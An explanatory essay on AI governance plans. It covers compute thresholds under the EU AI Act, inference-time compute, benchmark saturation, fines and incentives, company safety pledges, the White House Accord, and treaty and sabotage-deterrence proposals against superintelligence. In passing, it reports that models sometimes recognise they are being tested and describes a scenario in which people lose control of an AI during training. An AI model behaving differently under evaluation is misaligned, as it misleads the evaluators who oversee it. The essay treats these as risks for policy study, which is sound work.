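The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Under *Article 51* (AI Act Service Desk), the law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities, and so belongs in this class, if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. *Recital 111* (AI Act Service Desk) counts operations used for pre-training, generating synthetic data and fine-tuning. It describes the total as an approximation of capability and says lawmakers should adjust the threshold as technology changes.

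The EU meant the figure to single out the most advanced models. According to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), only a handful of companies were developing models with systemic risk, and a training run of that size cost tens of millions of euros. California set its threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶, the same as in President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023. CFG's comparisons put GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, at roughly 10²⁵ operations. The European threshold was therefore close to the compute used to train that year's best models, and the higher American threshold was aimed at the models that would follow them.

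*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) explains why computation appeals to regulators. Training a model with more computation reduces its errors fairly predictably. Officials can also count operations, detect large data centres and deny people access to chips, which only a few firms make. Before training begins, when there is no model to test for dangerous abilities, developers already know roughly how much computation they will use.

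### What has weakened the threshold

Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, told the legal news service Out-Law that many models had probably passed the EU's threshold. He added that the Chinese company DeepSeek had shown that developers can reach frontier capabilities with less computation. The EU would have to raise the threshold to spare ordinary models and lower it to cover efficient ones, so no single number can fix both problems.

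Even within one company, the newest model isn't always the one that took the most training. GPT-5 reportedly used less training computation than GPT-4.5, its predecessor at OpenAI, so ranking the two by that measure would have put them in the wrong order.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists several ways to get a capable model with relatively little computation. In distillation, a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one to get similar abilities with much less computation. Fine-tuning, which is further training for a particular purpose, typically takes less than 1 per cent of the computation of the original training. The EU does count fine-tuning, but so small an addition will seldom push a model over the threshold. The paper also cites the computer scientist Sara Hooker, who considers fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk"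 because the relation between computation and risk is uncertain and changes quickly.

Computation at the time of use is probably the hardest problem. *Beyond Training* (2026) gives an example in which a capability that takes 10²⁶ training operations in a model that answers in a single pass might take only 10²⁴ in one that makes many attempts or reasons for longer. The second model would fall below both the European and Californian thresholds. *Beyond Training* found no existing regime that imposes duties based on computation at the time of use.

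Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, points out in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that the gains from this substitution level off. Given 100,000 times as much computation per answer, a model as capable as GPT-4 might be unable to use most of it. But companies were quickly finding ways to raise the limit on how much models can use, and Ord concluded that the trend threatens to break the whole approach.

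One possible repair is to count both kinds of computation. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* suggests a weighted sum of their logarithms, which we can write as

score = *a* log₁₀(training operations) + *b* log₁₀(operations per answer).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the weights *a* and *b* are both 1. A model that took 10²⁶ operations to train and uses 10¹⁴ per answer scores 26 + 14 = 40. A model that took 10²⁴ to train and uses 10¹⁶ per answer scores 24 + 16 = 40. The formula treats them as equally capable, although their training differed by a factor of 100. The paper calls the measure imperfect. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) notes that the right weights are hard to find because the exchange rate between the two kinds of computation can vary from task to task. A developer also cannot know, when training ends, how much computation its customers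 will buy.

Ord sees serious problems with a combined count and suggests a simpler rule. The law would cover every model above 10²⁶ operations, plus any model above a lower threshold, such as 10²⁴, that its developer has trained to benefit from long reasoning. This would cover the efficient reasoning models, but someone would have to decide which kinds of training count, and many developers might have a stake in that decision.

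### The case for a cheap first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds accept most of these criticisms. *Defending Compute Thresholds* argues that lawmakers use them mainly because they are an easy, if imperfect, way to identify potentially dangerous systems in advance. Despite its criticism of them, *Beyond Training* also considers them useful for a first screening, but not for governing what happens once a model is in use.

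How accurate a compute threshold has to be depends on what happens when a model exceeds it. If the developer has to notify a regulator and run some tests, a false alarm does little harm. A threshold that works tolerably well for that purpose can be a poor basis for a ban. In CFG's Big AI scenario, the United States in 2027 effectively bans the open release of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, when the largest companies are heading for more than 10²⁸. The ban therefore reaches open developers whose models took a hundredth of the computation used at the frontier.

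Missing a dangerous model is worse than a false alarm, and the EU has a second way to identify dangerous models. The Commission can designate a model as having systemic risk because of its capabilities or impact, even if its training computation is below the threshold. It can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. The plan then depends less on the threshold and more on whether the panel and the Commission notice dangerous models in time.

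### Thresholds based on capability or company size

Regulating what a model can do would be more direct. For example, a law could impose duties once a model can give a novice serious help in making a biological weapon, whether that ability came from a huge training run or a clever algorithm. The EU's definition already works this way in principle. High-impact capabilities put a model in the systemic-risk class, and the operation count is a shortcut for presuming that a model has them.

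Capability thresholds can fail because nobody can test a model until it exists, and by then someone could steal it or the company might already be using it internally. In the Diplomacy scenario, a fictional company warns that people could lose control of a powerful AI during training, before any final test. Testing a model alone can also underestimate the risk, because users may make it more capable. In the Plateau scenario, a company publishes a model but holds back the software that turns it into a reliable agent, and volunteers soon write their own. Capability tests also need the same scarce evaluators as the audit plans, and models sometimes recognise that they are being tested.

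Company size is much easier to check. The $500 million revenue condition in Illinois relies on ordinary accounts, spares start-ups, and doesn't become obsolete when someone improves an algorithm. But revenue is a poor measure of danger. The research collective that strips the safeguards from the published model in Plateau may earn nothing, and in Arms race the most worrying systems belong to governments. If cheaper training lets small companies reach the frontier, a size threshold will miss them. In a plateau, it would still cover large companies whose products had turned out to be fairly harmless.

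Lawmakers can combine tests, as Illinois does by requiring both high revenue and high training computation. If, for example, each of two tests independently misses 20 per cent of dangerous models, a law that applies only when a model meets both tests misses 36 per cent (1 − 0.8 × 0.8). A law that applies when a model meets either test misses 4 per cent (0.2 × 0.2), but it covers more harmless developers. Requiring both tests is reasonable for burdensome duties, and requiring either is reasonable for a duty as light as registration.

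### Sixteen months of delay

The EU recently postponed part of the AI Act, which makes it a convenient case for testing a plan's dates. The postponed rules cover "high-risk" uses of AI, such as in hiring, education, credit and border control, and were due to apply from 2 August 2026. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) describes the amending law, which took effect on 27 July 2026 and moved the start of most duties to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. Many of the technical standards that companies need to comply were still unfinished.

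A planner can judge a delay to a rule by estimating how much AI will change in that time. If some measure of AI's ability doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2 to the power *D*/*d* during a delay of *D* months. One such measure is METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate, where length is how long a skilled person would need. If the horizon doubles every four months, it doubles four times during a 16-month delay, growing 16-fold. A developer whose model could do one-hour tasks at the start would have a model that could do 16-hour tasks, or about two working days, by the end.

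The doubling time is contested, and estimates depend heavily on the period chosen. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gave 89 days for the period since 2024 but about 196 days for the whole series since 2019.

| Doubling time | Growth over 16 months | Growth over 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days (METR, since 2024) | 44 times | about 300 times |
| 4 months | 16 times | 64 times |
| 196 days (METR, since 2019) | 5.6 times | 13 times |
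| 2 years (an invented slow case) | 1.6 times | 2 times |

The horizon doesn't have to keep growing at any past rate. In the Plateau scenario, agents keep losing track of long tasks, and the horizon might hardly grow.

A sixteenfold increase in task length also does not mean a sixteenfold increase in danger. A program that ranks job applicants can discriminate just as much with old technology, so the main effect of postponing rules for it may be another 16 months of the same harm. The calculation matters more for an agent that runs the whole recruitment process, because standards that suit the ranking program may not suit the agent. The people writing those standards could use the table to check whether their draft would still make sense if AI could handle tasks 5, 16 or 44 times as long. The delay applies only to the chapter on high-risk systems, so it does not postpone the duties on general-purpose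 models.

### Building in a way to adjust

The Commission had originally proposed that a trigger, meaning a condition written into the plan, would start the high-risk duties, which would have been more flexible than fixed dates. CMS's *Digital omnibus on AI* explains that the duties would have started six months after the Commission confirmed that standards or other guidance were available, or twelve months after for AI in products, with final dates in case confirmation never came. The European Parliament's *MEPs support postponement of certain rules on artificial intelligence* reports that MEPs wanted fixed dates instead, for predictability and legal certainty.

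Both the trigger and the fixed date have drawbacks. If the Commission had confirmed the standards on 1 January 2027, the trigger would have started the duties for stand-alone systems on 1 July, five months before the date that lawmakers eventually fixed. But companies would have had only six months' notice, and the Commission would have faced pressure to confirm early or late. The trigger allowed for slow work on standards, but neither version adjusted for fast progress in AI, because neither linked the start date to what AI could do.

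If-then commitments make that link. A company or government states in advance which safeguard must follow if a model shows a certain ability. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* proposes such triggers for public bodies. Stricter access controls, independent review, more human oversight or suspension would start automatically if particular capabilities, patterns of incidents or signs of misuse appeared. The framework is meant to remain usable whether progress slows, continues or accelerates, but it is a synthesis of other work and nobody has tested it yet.

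People who disagree about the future can still agree on a conditional commitment. Someone who expects AI progress to plateau can accept a strict duty that she thinks will never apply. But the commitment has to specify a measurement, the value that triggers action, the required action and a deadline, and it should name someone other than the developer to decide whether the condition is met. "If the model becomes dangerous, we will take appropriate measures" is too vague to bind anyone. Under pressure, a company can break even a precise promise. When CFG considered a company that had crossed one of its own safety thresholds without the necessary safeguards, CFG was very uncertain whether the company would pause or find a way to continue.

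Scheduled reviews help with changes that nobody thought to write into a trigger. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI* suggests a review every three or six months. If the time horizon doubled every four months, it would grow by a factor of about 1.7 between quarterly reviews and 2.8 between half-yearly ones. Over five years it would double 15 times, growing almost 33,000-fold. On that forecast, a five-year review cycle would be much too slow for AI, though it may be frequent enough for a building code.

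A review changes nothing unless somebody has the power to act on it. The AI Act gives the Commission that power through delegated acts, which are secondary rules it can adopt without sending the whole law back through the legislature. The Commission must amend the compute threshold, or add benchmarks and other indicators, when this is necessary to keep up with the state of the art. The threshold was still 10²⁵ in the consolidated text of July 2026. The Commission may have good reasons for waiting, since it can also designate models one by one, but having the power to update the threshold doesn't guarantee that it will do so when needed. A deadline for a reasoned decision, even a decision to change nothing, would make inaction easier to notice.

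### When the measurement runs out

A trigger also fails if the test behind it stops working. A rule might require an independent review once a model can do tasks that take a skilled person 40 hours. By May 2026 the best models had become too good for METR's current set of tasks, and METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. An official could then tell that a model was above 16 hours but not whether it had reached 40, so the review might never start, however capable the model was.

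Benchmarks generally saturate, meaning that they stop distinguishing between more capable systems. CFG used RE-Bench, METR's set of seven AI research tasks, to describe how far AI research is automated in each scenario. A score of 0 matches METR's starting solution, 1 matches a strong reference solution, and the best score in 2024 was 0.75. CFG expects the benchmark to saturate before about 1.7. By then, the cautious licensing world of the Diplomacy scenario and the runaway world of Take-off could have nearly the same score, and a regulator who relied on this score alone would have trouble telling them apart.

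Planners can prepare for this by requiring developers to apply the next level of safeguards when the leading models exceed a test's reliable range. Those safeguards would stay in place until an independent body confirmed, using a better test, that the models were below the threshold. Developers would then have a strong reason to help pay for harder tests. The rule can produce false alarms, because a model may score near the maximum on a programming test without being able to do anything dangerous. It is therefore safer to use several kinds of evidence, such as incident reports, records of how developers use AI internally, and expert judgement. Each has weaknesses, but they are unlikely to all become unreliable at the same time.

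### If powerful AI is decades away

Slow AI progress also needs a plan, though people who worry about rapid progress sometimes assume it doesn't. Rules still have drawbacks when progress is slow, and compute thresholds can work poorly. Starting from xAI's Grok 3, at an estimated 4.6 × 10²⁶ operations, CFG assumes that the largest training run at first grows by a factor of 2.5 a year in Plateau and 3.5 in Take-off. After one year, the largest run would be about 1.15 × 10²⁷ operations in Plateau and 1.6 × 10²⁷ in Take-off. Both are more than ten times California's threshold, even though AI progress is slowing in Plateau and AI is starting to improve itself in Take-off.

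Falling prices would gradually extend the compute threshold to more developers. Suppose a run of 10²⁵ operations costs €30 million today and the price halves every three years (an invented rate). Ten years later the run would cost about €3 million. A rule for a handful of rich companies would then apply to many small firms and universities, whose models might be no more dangerous than the ones people had used safely for a decade. A capability threshold would do better, since these models would not reach it and their developers would pay only for the tests. Inflation would also lower a revenue threshold in real terms. At 3 per cent a year, $500 million in 20 years would buy what about $277 million buys now.

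The size of the loss depends on what the plan requires. Incident reports and published safety frameworks take staff time. Yearly audits also require fees and occupy experts who could have worked on existing harms, such as fraud. A licensing system can protect large companies from competitors for decades. A cap on training or a long pause would cause the largest loss, because people would go without useful medicines, tools and research to avoid a danger that was never close. Public testing laboratories and better security for data centres would lose less of their value, since governments can also use them against ordinary cybercrime.

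An expiry clause limits these costs by ending a rule on a set date unless the legislature renews it. If powerful AI is 30 years away, a rule that costs society $100 million a year could cost $3 billion before it prevents anything. With a five-year expiry clause, the legislature would have to reconsider the rule once it had cost $500 million. The clause also makes compromise easier, because sceptics know they will not have to win a repeal.

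The rule could expire just before it is needed. In one ending of the Plateau scenario, a single large training run succeeds in 2027 after years of disappointment. Policymakers treat it as an isolated success, and within months outsiders have removed the safeguards from a comparable open model. If the law had lapsed by then, legislators could not rebuild it in time. They can reduce this risk by letting only the expensive duties expire and keeping the small office that tests models and collects incident reports. They can also write a trigger that restores the duties if that office finds a sharp rise in capability, though this trigger too could fail if models already score near the maximum on the office's tests.

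## Will companies and governments go along with the plan?

A trigger or an expiry date helps only if companies and governments obey the rule while it is in force. To judge whether they will, a planner can ask what each actor would gain by complying, evading, lobbying or leaving.

Suppose a law requires AI developers to show that a new model is safe before they sell it. Complying takes money and time, though it may win customers' trust and keep out smaller competitors that cannot afford the tests. A developer could evade the law by using the model only inside the company, or by calling it an update of an old one. It could also lobby to delay the law. If the law would cost the developer $1 billion a year, spending $100 million on lobbying is worthwhile if it raises the chance of a one-year delay by more than ten percentage points. Finally, the developer could stop selling in that country, and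 it probably will if compliance costs more than it earns there.

Governments face similar choices. A state that enforces the law strictly may lose investment to a neighbour that doesn't, and voters rarely reward officials for preventing a disaster. A plan passes this test if it still works acceptably well when each company and government does what suits it best. If it doesn't, the planner can try to change their incentives, for instance by adding penalties.

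### How much does a fine deter?

In an illustrative example, a company with a yearly turnover of $50 billion breaks a European AI rule and, if caught, faces a fine of 3 per cent of turnover, or $1.5 billion. If the chance of detection is 50 per cent, the expected fine is $750 million, or about five and a half days of the company's revenue.

The expected fine looks small as a share of revenue, but if the company keeps a tenth of its revenue as profit, the fine is 15 per cent of a year's profit, which shareholders would notice. The company will also consider what it gains by breaking the rule. If skipping the safety tests lets it release a model three months early, and this is worth $2 billion, breaking the rule is profitable. It would be profitable even if detection were certain, because the full fine is $0.5 billion less than the gain, so hiring more inspectors would not solve the problem.

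The power to restrict market access changes the result. Suppose the company earns a fifth of its turnover, $10 billion a year, in the EU, and the regulator can also take its products off the European market for six months. If caught, the company loses $1.5 billion in fines and $5 billion in sales. The expected cost rises to $3.25 billion, or nearly 24 days of revenue, and the violation no longer pays. The chance of detection could fall to about 31 per cent before it paid again. (Lost sales somewhat overstate the loss, since the company saves the cost of serving those customers.)

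| Sanction | Cost if caught | Expected cost at 50% detection | Does a violation worth $2 billion pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine only | $1.5 billion | $0.75 billion | Yes |
| Fine and a certain six-month ban | $6.5 billion | $3.25 billion | No |
| Fine and a one-in-five chance of the ban | $2.5 billion on average | $1.25 billion | Yes |

The last row matters because officials may hesitate to ban a product that hospitals and banks use every day. If the company thinks officials would follow through only one time in five, the threat of a ban no longer deters it. A milder sanction that officials would use, such as blocking the new model while the old one stays on sale, could work better.

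Even a credible ban won't make every company comply. A company that expects to go bankrupt unless it releases first has little to fear from a fine or a ban. Another company may decide that the European market isn't worth the cost of compliance and leave. That may be acceptable if the rule protects European job applicants from discrimination. It is much less acceptable if the rule is meant to prevent a catastrophe that could start anywhere, because the company can keep building the same model elsewhere. Leaving becomes more expensive when several large markets adopt the same rule.

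### What companies did with their 2023 promises

Companies face no fines for breaking voluntary promises, so whether they keep them gives some idea of how they act when the main pressure is on their reputation. In July 2023, seven AI companies made eight commitments to the White House, including letting outsiders test their models and protecting model weights (the trained parameters) from theft. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024.

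Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for public evidence up to the end of 2024 that each of the 16 companies had met them. The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 per cent, and Apple lowest, with 13 per cent. The average for the security of model weights was only 17 per cent, and 11 companies scored zero.

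These scores probably understate what the companies did. Wang and colleagues counted only what companies published about themselves, and most of the commitments did not include a promise to publish anything. A company might keep its security measures private to avoid helping thieves. Some of the 16 hardly develop models, so a promise to guard model weights had little to do with their business. But a high score doesn't show that the promise changed anything, because the company might have done the same things without it. The White House set up no way to monitor the commitments, and nobody can now reconstruct what the companies would otherwise have done.

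The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading developers, had the six highest scores, all at least 60 per cent. This fits the idea that companies keep promises that resemble what they already want to do, though larger companies may also just publish more. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what counts as fulfilment, suit each company's role, and require companies to report publicly on what they did, for example after six months.

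### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

A promise is harder to keep when keeping it would mean falling behind. In September 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, an if-then commitment that required stricter safeguards for more capable models. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis on the blog of the research organisation GovAI, that Anthropic had committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put the required safeguards in place in time. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the commitment to pause.

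Anthropic's main argument, in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), is that if one developer paused while others continued with weak safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace. The developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research, and the world might end up less safe. Anthropic added that this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for.

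Anthropic (2026) also described practical problems in its announcement. Its capability thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high either. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available before the trials ended. The company had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments to act, but American politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth. Some of the strictest safeguards might also be impossible for one company to implement alone. Anthropic cited a RAND report's conclusion that protecting model weights from the most capable state hackers was not currently possible and would probably require help from national security agencies.

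Someone applying the incentive test could have predicted much of this. The pledge placed little burden on Anthropic in 2023, when no model was near the higher thresholds, and the burden would have been greatest when the pledge applied. The pledge also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, as Williams and Freund point out.

People disagree about how much Anthropic had promised. From its second version, the policy had a footnote that allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones. Even so, many people had understood the pledge as binding, and Williams and Freund fault Anthropic for not correcting them. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many close observers think Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now consider such promises from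 any AI company worthless.

Williams and Freund came to view the change more favourably. They would rather a company be honest about its limits than keep a pledge it won't follow, and they note that Anthropic did not lower its existing safeguards. Anthropic also promised to publish an assessment of its models' overall risk every three to six months. But they worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies and offer nothing in return.

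Anthropic would still delay a highly capable model in two situations. If it has clear evidence of a significant lead, it would wait for a strong safety case for as long as the lead lasts. If it has strong evidence that every competitor at the frontier has strong safety measures, it would hold the model back until its own measures were at least as good. A company has much less reason to abandon these commitments, because it either has time to spare or knows that its competitors bear the same burden. Neither commitment covers a close race against a careless competitor, which is when a pause might matter most.

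The old policy still had lasting effects. To comply with it, Anthropic built better filters against requests for help with biological and chemical weapons. Eleven other companies adopted similar frameworks, and lawmakers in California, New York and the EU drew on them. An advocate could reasonably support a voluntary promise as a trial version of a law, even if they expect the company to change it, as Anthropic did with its policy four more times by 8 July 2026.

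### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. No court or regulator can enforce it. According to a briefing by the law firm Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the accord is one page long, and under it each company will monitor its models for dangerous abilities and keep them from hacking into other systems. An internal team will check that these controls work, and so will an independent outsider.

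The fourth layer is a committee of independent board members, which receives reports from both the internal team and the outsider. But the accord provides for no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The companies will meet regularly to agree on standards.

The accord improves on the 2023 commitments by providing for outside checks, but a company could still choose a lenient evaluator and a narrow set of tests and truthfully claim to have kept its word. Unless the company publishes the evaluator's findings, outsiders will have as much trouble as Wang and colleagues had finding out what it did.

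On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force of senior officials to coordinate federal policy. According to Crowell & Moring, it will consult companies, consumers, religious organisations and others, and report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, or by about the start of February 2027. An executive order signed on the same day as the accord asked officials to propose a federal definition of "super intelligence" within 60 days. These steps could lead to binding rules, but they don't commit the government to any.

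### When the government changes

President Biden issued an executive order on AI in October 2023, and President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025. Wang and colleagues note that the voluntary commitments companies made in 2023 were not undone. This may be more because the commitments required little than because they were strong.

A president can cancel a predecessor's executive order with a signature, but repealing a federal law normally also takes a majority in both chambers of Congress. Suppose each of the next three elections has a 50 per cent chance of producing a president who opposes a rule, and a 20 per cent chance of producing a president and a Congress who both oppose it. If opponents always repeal the rule when they can, an executive order has a 12.5 per cent chance (0.5³) of surviving all three elections, and a law has about a 51 per cent chance (0.8³).

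Legal form is only part of the explanation, because a government can also leave a law unused. Only the Attorney General can enforce the Illinois audit law, for example, so a successor who disliked it could decline to enforce it without a repeal. A rule is safer if people outside the government have a reason to defend it. Companies that have already paid to comply may not want cheaper competitors to escape the cost, and auditors will want to keep their clients. A rule is probably easiest to remove before it takes effect, when fewer companies and auditors have a stake in it.

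A rule is also more likely to last if several jurisdictions adopt it. The compute threshold in Biden's order, for example, survives in the laws of California and Illinois. A new president could not remove it from those laws by signing an order, though Congress could try to override them.

A rule that is hard to repeal is also hard to correct, which is a problem in a field that changes as fast as AI. Legislators can write the basic duty into law and let an agency update the numbers, as the EU does with its compute threshold. But a hostile government could then raise the threshold until the law covered nobody. The law could make this harder by requiring the agency to publish its reasons and allowing courts to review them.

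### A treaty to stop superintelligence

No government can fine a rival power, so if states are racing to build artificial superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly all mental tasks), a plan has to give them reasons of their own to stop.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that studies the dangers of advanced AI. Scher and colleagues argue that nobody knows how to make superintelligence safe, and that even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction is unacceptable. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Their treaty would therefore start with the United States and China and expand to as many other countries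 as possible.

The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 AI chips outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. People could keep using existing models.

The most controversial part is a ban on some AI research. Without it, the treaty's limits on chips would gradually stop working, because better methods reduce the computation needed to reach a given level of ability. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that this requirement falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a result that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take about 4 × 10²¹ in five years (10²⁴ ÷ 3⁵), which is below even the level at which the treaty requires monitoring. A single invention can also produce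 roughly two years' progress at once. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the necessary computation by an estimated factor of 7.2.

The plan needs an enormous amount of verification. Governments would have to find existing AI chips, track new ones, and check whether owners were training new models or only running old ones. At first, inspectors would need continuous physical access. Research is harder to inspect than chips, so governments would rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence about the thousands or tens of thousands of people with the right skills.

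Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their proposed treaty does not exist, that a state could run a secret project, and that inspections might leak sensitive information. Because the chips would still exist, a government that abandoned the treaty might also build superintelligence before others could stop it. Since political will is lacking, they propose starting with transparency and confidence-building, then adding restrictions as leaders become more worried. To stop a forbidden project, they rely on sanctions and, if those fail, on other ways of disrupting it.

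### Deterrence by threat of sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) doubt that great powers would stop voluntarily. Armies want some of the abilities that would trigger a halt, such as hacking, and each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. They call a treaty without verification "toothless". The MIRI draft partly answers this objection by including verification, but armies would still want the forbidden abilities.

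Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to restrain each other by threatening sabotage. A state that built superintelligence could use it to dominate the others, or could lose control of it and endanger everyone. Other states would therefore have a reason to disable the project, and large data centres are hard to defend against hackers, disloyal employees and missiles. They call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after nuclear mutual assured destruction. A state could start with spying and covert interference in training, then move to open cyberattacks, strikes on data centres and, in the worst case, wider hostilities.

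This plan doesn't need a treaty, but it needs good information. A state cannot deter a dangerous project it fails to notice, and it might attack an ordinary data centre that it mistakes for one. Hendrycks and colleagues expect espionage to provide much of the information. They also think the threat of sabotage would help states demand inspections. Eventually, AI systems might inspect a site and report only whether it complied, without revealing secrets.

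According to the paper, a state can expect sabotage if any rival believes its project is too dangerous, so one false alarm could start a conflict. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to lower this risk by agreeing on what each step of escalation means, putting data centres far from cities and preferring cyberattacks to missiles. They also say dangerous AI must stay in the hands of "rational actors", and that the standoff should not last for decades.

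### Does racing defeat itself?

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) respond to people who want the United States to build superintelligence before China does. The case for racing assumes that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that states are rational and well informed. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions for the sake of argument and conclude that a race would be extremely dangerous for the country that tried to win it.

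If rivals expect to end up defenceless, they may attack before the project is finished. AI would also have to improve extremely fast to give a decisive advantage, which makes losing control of it more likely. Even if everything went well technically, the few people in charge of the system could overpower their own country's democratic institutions.

Katzke and Futerman therefore see the situation as a trust dilemma, in which each state wants to hold back as long as the other does. In their table of payoffs, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, their text implies that it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state that thinks its rival will hold back with probability *q* can expect 10*q* from holding back and 2*q* + (1 − *q*) from racing. Holding back is better whenever *q* is above 1/9, or about 11 per cent, so on these numbers even poor verification would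 be enough.

The result depends heavily on what a lone winner gets. If we raise that payoff from 2 to 12, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is better whatever the rival does, so no degree of trust makes restraint worthwhile. People who want to race often seem to have something like this game in mind.

Another example from the paper requires stronger verification. The United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't. If it considers a Chinese success as bad as losing control, it will build. Inspections would change that decision only if they brought the 20 per cent below 10, so the United States would need to be more than 90 per cent confident that China wasn't building superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman would add the risks of war and of tyranny at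 home. If these raised the total danger of building to, say, 40 per cent, the United States would need to be only a little over 60 per cent confident.

Katzke and Futerman think verification is feasible because a superintelligence project would need huge data centres that satellites can see. They take seriously a finding by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman that arms control often fails because inspections that reveal enough to prove compliance also reveal military secrets. States could reduce this problem by keeping the largest training centres separate from the computers their armed forces use. But Katzke and Futerman concede that control would be harder if developers could spread training over many sites or needed far less computation. Either change would also make it harder to find a project to sabotage.

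They disagree with the other two papers about force. They think states that understood the danger would hardly need enforcement, because the prospect of conflict would be enough. Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to break any treaty not backed by a threat of force, and the MIRI draft keeps forceful measures in reserve.

### Leaders who don't follow their interests

All of these arguments depend on leaders understanding their situation and acting on it, and real leaders often don't. They can be badly informed, proud, ill, or more worried about the next election than about a rival's data centres. Scher and colleagues believe that leaders would act if they understood the risk of extinction, but people regularly fail to act on risks they understand. Katzke and Futerman explicitly assume that states are rational and do not argue for it.

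Policy can also change quickly under a single leader. In June 2026 Trump ordered a voluntary scheme for the government to examine frontier models before release. By the end of September he was endorsing what he called "self-policing" by companies, which Crowell & Moring describe as apparently the opposite direction. Political support for any plan that relied on the June approach therefore became doubtful after about three months.

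Small chances of bad judgement add up over time. Suppose that deterrence works only if the leaders of two powers both act sensibly, and that each has a 97 per cent chance of doing so in any given year. If the chances are independent, the probability that deterrence lasts ten years is 0.97²⁰, or about 54 per cent.

A planner can therefore repeat the incentive test, each time imagining that one leader acts against their own interests. Deterrence by sabotage needs far stronger protection against one person's mistakes than an audit law does. An erratic head of government might delay enforcement of an audit law for a few years, but under deterrence by sabotage the same person could order a strike on a foreign data centre because of a rumour.

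Some protections are fairly simple to design. Inspections can continue automatically unless several officials agree to stop them. A strike can require the consent of more than one person, and technical staff on both sides can keep a direct line open when their leaders aren't speaking. But these safeguards also constrain good leaders. A rule requiring three signatures may prevent a reckless attack but may also delay the shutdown of an AI system that really is out of control.

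## What happens if the plan is weakened, collapses or is abused?

Governments rarely enact a plan as its drafters wrote it. Legislators drop the parts that would lose them votes, a later government pulls out, or officials use the new powers for purposes the drafters never had in mind. An advocate who wins the public argument will probably get one of these outcomes, so it makes sense to assess them before advocating the plan.

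Four cases cover most of the possibilities: full adoption, partial adoption (only some parts, or weaker versions of them), collapse after some years, and use by officials or companies for their own ends. The table compares an ambitious treaty whose parts depend on one another with a package of separate measures. Scores are relative to having no plan, so a negative score means the plan backfired.

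*Invented numbers, for illustration only*

| Case | Chance | Treaty | Separate measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full adoption | 20% | 10 | 4 |
| Partial adoption | 50% | -2 | 2 |
| Collapse | 20% | -4 | 0 |
| Abuse | 10% | -6 | -2 |
| Weighted total | | -0.4 | 1.6 |

The treaty is much better than the domestic package if governments adopt all of it, but they probably won't. The two plans would tie at 2.0 if the chance of full adoption rose to 40 per cent and the chance of partial adoption fell to 30 per cent. In practice the cases overlap, and the odds would differ between a treaty and a domestic package. But even an advocate who distrusts all the probabilities can see that the treaty does harm in three of the four cases.

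### When only some parts pass

The low-regret recommendations of Fist and colleagues mostly work separately. If Congress funded the government's AI testing body and ignored the other 22 recommendations, the testing would still be useful. In MIRI's draft treaty, however, the limits on chips would gradually stop working if governments refused the limits on research.

Some problems have no piecemeal solution, so a plan that needs every part can still be a good one. Its drafters can lower the risk by making one part depend on another. Under a treaty, for example, limits on training could start only when inspectors have access to both countries' data centres.

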